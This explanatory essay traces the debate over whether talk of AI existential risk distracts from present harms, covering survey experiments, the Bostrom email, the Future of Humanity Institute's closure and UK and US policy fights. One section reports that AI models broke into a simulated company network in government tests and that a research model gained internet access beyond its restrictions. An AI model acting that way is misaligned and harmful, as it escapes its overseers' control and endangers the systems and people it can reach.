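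- The letter warned of floods of propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan worried more about people trusting careless output, such as the 77 financial articles that the news site CNET drafted with an automated tool, 41 of which contained errors.
- The letter asked about automating all jobs. They pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour.
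- The letter feared loss of control over civilisation. They feared that attackers would take over AI assistants and steal people's personal data.

They wrote that worries about existential risk had "sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources" from these problems. They also thought the letter would help the companies it was meant to restrain, by making their products look otherworldly and giving them a reason to keep their models secret. They proposed rules on product safety and consumer protection, and suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

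A reader can reject everything Gebru and Torres say about eugenics and still accept that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Seth Lazar, who considers the TESCREAL account highly polemical, also doubted that extinction deserved priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that history shows that the greatest risks from a technology come from the people who control it. But in 2023, supporters of the distraction claim offered little evidence for it beyond the observation that attention is limited.

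### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, later tested the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

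In each of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. Another group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what the news was about. In the first experiment, participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

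The table gives the effect of reading about existential threats. The adjusted P value estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce an effect at least that large, after a correction for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
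| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

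If headlines about existential threats had distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms would have fallen. The only rating that fell was for the impact of immediate harms in the second experiment. People who had read about existential threats rated it 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they saw.

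The paper's title is slightly stronger than these numbers support, since they show no *consistent* distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The experiments also leave out much of what the critics were complaining about. Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not grants, press coverage or legislators' time. The control group read nothing, so the experiments did not test the effect of replacing a story about a false arrest with one about extinction, a choice newspaper editors face because front-page space is limited. Reading five headlines in one sitting may also affect people differently from months of coverage.

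### Which messages move people

A later survey suggests that extinction competes poorly for the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

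This method ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked theme could still persuade some people. The researchers were also not neutral. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand rules against AI risks, including extinction. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children, as their test supports. But because they fear extinction themselves, they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail.

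Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the pause letter. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides connected with chatbots. Those reports of a present harm got people interested in regulation after three years of warnings about extinction had failed to. If anything, campaigners against existential risk now have a motive to talk more about present harms.

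The people who allocate grants and write laws could still be distracted from present harms. There are few of them, and a small group of donors or scientists can persuade them without changing public opinion.

### Money, companies and lawmakers

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects, if they occur, distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

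Swoboda and colleagues find the first premise mostly unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Technology executives are prominent in debates about AI, but other people take part too, and Swoboda and colleagues attribute the executives' prominence to the power and resources they already had. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also dispute the second premise, arguing that attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They cite steady or growing search interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. In November 2023, for instance,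 ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million to work on AI in the public interest.

One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and has an obvious interest in the answer. The others are at universities and a military academy. Their reasoning is mostly sound, but some of their evidence is thin. They doubt that companies steer discussion towards the future partly because Google's chief executive once called his company's biased AI images "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, but one response can't show what companies usually do. The laws they cite show that politicians can deal with both kinds of risk, but not how much more they would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. They also concede that there may be some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, might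 do little to prevent a loss of control. Their four effects leave out Gebru's point about blame, so their analysis doesn't answer it.

Narayanan, one of the claim's best-known supporters, has since given it up. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he wrote on social media, "I was wrong about the distraction argument", and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions from the effect on groups that lobby for policy, and said the feared effect on those groups had not appeared either. He thought that since Biden's order, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, but as a former supporter of the claim he had good reason to look for evidence in its favour.

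### Whether the risk is still hypothetical

The distraction claim also assumes that only present harms are real. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that defends paying attention to existential risk, quotes the *Washington Post* calling it "a purely hypothetical risk" and *Nature* telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". This was a fair description of the systems on sale in 2023, but it has since become much less accurate.

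In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. But an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

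Neither event shows that AI will kill everyone, and extinction remains hypothetical. But systems that could do great damage if they got out of control now exist, and a leading company has halted training because its restrictions failed. Bender and Hanna's description of AI as text machines that can't reason is no longer a good reason for lawmakers to ignore such problems.

Present harms have also become harder to separate from existential risks. A model that can break into networks can help a thief this year, and the same skill would help a system that its makers had lost control of. Kapoor and Narayanan were right in 2023 to call security a neglected present risk, but they were thinking of attacks on AI assistants, which required no leap in capability. The attacks in the institute's test did. People worried about existential risk had wanted developers' models watched for such leaps, and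 doing so now protects ordinary companies as well.

### Whether fear serves the companies

Gebru told the Truthdig audience to be sceptical of companies that say their all-knowing product needs regulation and then complain when regulation arrives. She said OpenAI had asked the United States Congress for rules and then talked of leaving the European Union over the rules there. Swoboda and colleagues reply that frightening people would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened voters and politicians tend to want more of it. Both can be right, because a company may welcome rules in general, for the prestige or because it expects to help write them, and still fight any particular rule that costs it money.

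The proposals Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in November 2026 are a better test because they are specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also wanted a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own benefit, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

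Sacks's charge is plausible on its face. Anthropic can afford evaluators and paperwork that might bankrupt a smaller rival, so a law that only rich companies can obey would protect its position. But some of these measures would also hurt Anthropic. A government that can block risky training can block Anthropic's, and a delay of two or three months would set back any company competing for the lead. A firm that wanted only the glamour of a dangerous product could give speeches about danger without offering regulators a veto. Whether a law would favor Anthropic depends much on its details, above all whether its duties fall only on the makers of the most powerful models and who appoints the evaluators.

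The distraction claim depends more on what Amodei's measures cover than on his motives. Blocking a risky training run would not pay an artist whose work a company had taken, or free someone whom face recognition had misidentified. Those people need the rules on data, labour and liability that Gebru and her colleagues have asked for since 2023, whether or not Congress adopts Amodei's measures.

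## How did the TESCREAL label and the Bostrom controversies enter the policy debates of 2023 and 2024?

The critics' distraction claim got much further with governments than their argument about eugenics. Politicians in Washington and London used versions of the distraction claim in 2023 and 2024, while the eugenics argument stayed mostly in newspapers, magazines and academic journals. But the eugenics argument had one episode that was easy for reporters to follow, the discovery of a racist email written by Nick Bostrom, whose book on superintelligence had done much to spread the fear of AI.

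### Bostrom's email and apology

In 1996 Bostrom was a 23-year-old student in London who sometimes wrote to the Extropians' mailing list. During a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, he claimed, in cruder words, that black people are less intelligent than white people, and added that he liked the sentence and thought it true. He denied disliking black people or wanting anyone to treat them badly, and said he might be wrong about the facts. He then used a racial slur to show how most people would hear him. He was arguing that such bluntness, which he and others on the list enjoyed, might not work on outsiders.

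Torres came across the email in 2022. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres describes writing to everyone in the thread until someone confirmed it was genuine. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), who apparently warned Bostrom. Bostrom published the email himself on January 9, 2023, and Sandberg shared it on Twitter within two days.

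In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message "disgusting" and said that it did not represent his views, "then or now". He said he had apologised for it within 24 hours in 1996. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and basic health care for unequal outcomes, including some differences in cognitive capacity. He left the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups to people who knew more about it. He wrote that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured wide parental choice over genetic screening, including for some enhancements. Gebru and Torres would call that second-wave eugenics, so on this point they and Bostrom disagree more about the name than about what he believes.

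The apology made things worse for Bostrom. Torres complained that he seemed more concerned with public relations than with the people he had insulted. Sandberg had suggested that the email had become more offensive as attitudes changed, but people who had been students in the 1990s replied that it would have shocked them then. Some effective altruists were unhappy too, and a contributor to *Linkpost: Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the apology read like damage control by someone who might still hold the same views to some degree.

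These critics had a point, because Bostrom rejected the email as a whole but never said that its claim about intelligence was false. It is also hard to see how the email misrepresented his views in 1996, since he wrote then that he thought the claim was true. Torres went further and found it difficult to avoid the conclusion that Bostrom still believes it. That doesn't follow, because someone who declines to discuss a question may have no opinion on it.

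Oxford suspended Bostrom while the university and its Faculty of Philosophy investigated him. On August 10, 2023, the university told him it had concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom has published only an excerpt from this finding. The excerpt does not discuss his academic work or the origins of longtermism, so it does not address Gebru and Torres's argument.

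### Why Oxford closed the institute

FHI closed on April 16, 2024, two days after First Monday published the TESCREAL paper. The paper cannot have caused the closure, because the faculty had decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. According to the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a university IT worker told one researcher in March that the institute was closing. Oxford's archive dates the deposit of the institute's final report (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024) to April 12, two days before the paper came out.

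The email is harder to rule out as a cause of the Future of Humanity Institute's closure, but the institute's trouble began about two years before Torres found it. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising from 2020. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The staff had a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number needed to get one small grant into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes, gave the institute £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of it went unspent because the faculty lacked the capacity to hire people and later froze hiring.

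Sandberg and his colleagues were not neutral, but he also blamed the institute. He wrote that they had put too little effort into university politics and had several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take their messages. Ough's interviews support this. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's staff cared about ideas that might improve the world and thought the paperwork beneath them. When staff got Open Philanthropy to ask the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, the university reacted badly. In his 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, criticised Bostrom for neglecting relations with the university.

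Bostrom told Ough that Oxford said it was closing FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. He asked whether the email had influenced the decision, and the university said it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account, but it has publicly cited only a regular review of how it organises research. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studies longtermist questions, stayed open in the same faculty at the time, which would be odd if Oxford had closed FHI to rid itself of longtermism.

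The email still harmed the institute. A former member told Ough that the affair had further damaged its reputation. During Bostrom's suspension, staff were looking for a way to save the institute, perhaps by moving it to the Faculty of Physics or out of Oxford. He could not contact them, and the university would not discuss the institute's future with them because that was a matter for the director. The affair may well have made a rescue less likely, but there is no evidence that it caused the closure.

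### From a racist email to AI risk

Torres published the Truthdig essay on January 23, 2023, two weeks after the apology. They meant the email as background to Bostrom's later writing. One of their examples is a 2017 book chapter in which Bostrom and Sandberg wrote that IQ "correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies". Bostrom and Sandberg cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which reached its result partly by including nonwhite people, who on average had more children and lower test scores. The chapter is better evidence than the email, because Bostrom was by then a professor writing for publication. But describing a correlation is not the same as proposing to change who has children, and he doesn't use the correlation in his warnings about AI.

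The essay contains little about AI and nothing about how governments should regulate it. Gebru connected the affair to those topics simply by being a well-known AI researcher who kept commenting on it. She had called longtermism "rooted in eugenics" on Twitter, and Truthdig quotes her saying that Bostrom's statement and Sandberg's defence of it were worse than the email, since both men had prepared them for publicity.

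Reporters linked the accusations of racism and eugenics to longtermism and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in their headlines. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* also named Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried as admirers of longtermism, and noted that critics considered Bostrom's worry about "dysgenic pressures" eugenicist. When FHI closed, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell used a phrase from Torres in its headline, *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. Someone who read only the headline would probably conclude that the accusation had led to the closure, but the article begins with Bostrom's and Sandberg's complaints about bureaucracy. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* guessed that Bankman-Fried's disgrace had affected Oxford's attitude, while 404 Media's *Institute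 That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quoted the institute's own explanation.

The scandal came too late to end the institute's ties to government. Bostrom had briefed a United Nations committee in 2015, and several of his colleagues had given evidence to the British Parliament. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted the institute's Toby Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly. Junior researchers had advised government departments on technology while on secondment. By 2024 former staff worked at the leading AI companies, in think tanks and in public agencies, where their influence did not depend on the institute or Bostrom's reputation.

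### The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the matter very carefully. About a week later, he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

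Critics replied that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI told the BBC that she was more worried about biased automated decisions that nobody can contest. In June the editors of Nature argued that talk of doomsday suits technology companies, hinders the regulation of harms that AI is causing now, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. They did not use the eugenics critique.

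The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered such commentators in *Big bang, low bar*. His rule is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, so calling extinction speculative is not a good enough reason to stop discussing it. Price was right about that, but his rule does not settle how much of a government's time extinction should take up or who should take part in the discussions, and Nature's editors had a reasonable complaint about both.

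The summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, confirmed part of that complaint. Two days before it opened, too late to change the guest list or the agenda, more than a hundred organisations and individuals sent Sunak a letter that the Trades Union Congress had helped to organise. The signatories made the distraction claim in its plainest form. They called the summit a missed opportunity and said it concentrated on remote existential risks and gave a prominent place to the companies that build AI systems, while leaving out the workers and communities whom AI affected most.

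Kamala Harris, then vice president of the United States, gave the argument its largest audience. In a speech in London on the day the summit opened, she described a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and a young father in prison because face recognition misidentified him. She asked whether such harms were not existential for the people affected. But she had first called AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons profound threats that demanded global action. She was therefore asking for work on both kinds of harm, and did not say that one distracted from the other.

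There is little evidence that Gebru and her colleagues influenced Harris's speech. People who shared their concerns did have access to the White House. In June 2023 President Biden met a group of AI experts that included Joy Buolamwini, Gebru's co-author on a study of bias in face analysis. But the administration had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with discrimination and unsafe automated systems, in October 2022, five months before the pause letter. Harris could have given much the same speech without either letter.

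### The House of Lords report

In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took up the distraction claim almost word for word. Its *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), published on February 2 after an inquiry with 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence, concluded that concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024), a summary for the public, said more bluntly that a "robot apocalypse is not likely". The committee wanted faster action on cybercrime, terrorism, child abuse images and disinformation, and better protection against discrimination.

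The committee treated catastrophic risk differently, defining it as an event with more than 1,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and tens of billions in damage. Its members thought such an event unlikely within three years but would not rule it out, and they worried that nobody had agreed on warning signs. They recommended mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models and called it naïve to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms. Many people who fear extinction wanted the same tests. The members also had a commercial motive that Gebru did not share. They thought Britain was missing business opportunities because the government concentrated on high-stakes safety, and they wanted more computing power and support for start-ups as well as more attention to present harms.

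One submission to the inquiry came close to the TESCREAL argument. Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths, sent in his evidence on September 1, 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit. McQuillan (2023), in *Written evidence submitted by The Department of Computing, Goldsmiths, University of London*, complained that British policy prioritized "the fake dangers of rogue AGI". Like Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on the Stochastic Parrots paper, he treated warnings of extinction as a kind of hype. He feared most that this sense of emergency would let companies take control of schools, hospitals and welfare offices without democratic debate.

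Near the end, McQuillan named right-wing libertarianism, accelerationism and "so-called long termism" as ideologies of Silicon Valley. He cited a 2021 Current Affairs essay by Torres. He did not use the word TESCREAL, although Torres had been promoting it for months, and he described these ideologies as "hard to pin down to a single label". He called them anti-democratic but did not mention eugenics.

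The committee's summary does not mention longtermism, effective altruism or eugenics. In it, the committee agrees with McQuillan that existential risk was getting too much attention, but members could have reached that view through other witnesses or on their own. They rejected much of what he told them. He thought the boom in language models might collapse within three years, while they compared the coming changes to the invention of the internet.

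### Where the TESCREAL label went

The label spread quickly in the press. The Financial Times columnist Anjana Ahuja wrote about it in May 2023, in a piece urging readers to examine what leading technologists believe. In mid-June, Torres reported in Truthdig that Business Insider and VentureBeat had also used or investigated the word. The Washington Spectator had run an article explaining the "weird ideologies" behind Silicon Valley's turn to the right. Marc Andreessen, one of the people the label was meant to criticize, had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

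Reporting on funding was more directly relevant to lawmakers. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico described how Open Philanthropy, which had also been FHI's biggest donor, helped to pay for AI policy staff in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told him they feared that these staff would direct attention to existential risk and away from present harms. Like Gebru and Torres's argument, this one concerned a movement's influence, but it rested on salaries and job placements that anyone could check. The reporting showed that effective altruists had paid for access, but showing what they did with it would require evidence of the advice these staff gave and how Congress acted on it.

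In 2024 Gina Helfrich, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, published a paper criticising the term "frontier AI", which the British government had used for the most capable models at the Bletchley summit. She argued that people who see AI as an existential risk had coined the phrase in 2023 and spread it through the government's taskforce and the summit. In her view, it shifted discussion towards the risks they cared about and gave a glamorous new name to models that were already doing harm. Helfrich has a good case that the wording helped one side, but her paper documents the influence of the people she criticises rather than that of their critics. It also came out after the summit, and officials and companies went on using the phrase.

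The term also appeared in the title of California's SB 1047, the largest American fight over AI law that year. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. A sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. Some opponents in the technology industry attacked its supporters for their ties to effective altruism. Several of them were investors who wanted less regulation of any kind, so criticism of the movement ended up helping companies that Gebru had spent years trying to restrain.

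Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, made the distraction claim against the bill in an August 2024 letter to Wiener. She wrote that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. His objection resembles the critics' demand that lawmakers look at how people use AI. But OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm had also lobbied against the bill, and it is unclear from Newsom's veto message whose arguments persuaded him.

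Lofgren's letter and Newsom's message do not contain the word TESCREAL, and Harris did not use it in London. Someone may have used it in a hearing or a private briefing, but nothing in these documents suggests that the history of eugenics changed a vote, an amendment or a veto.
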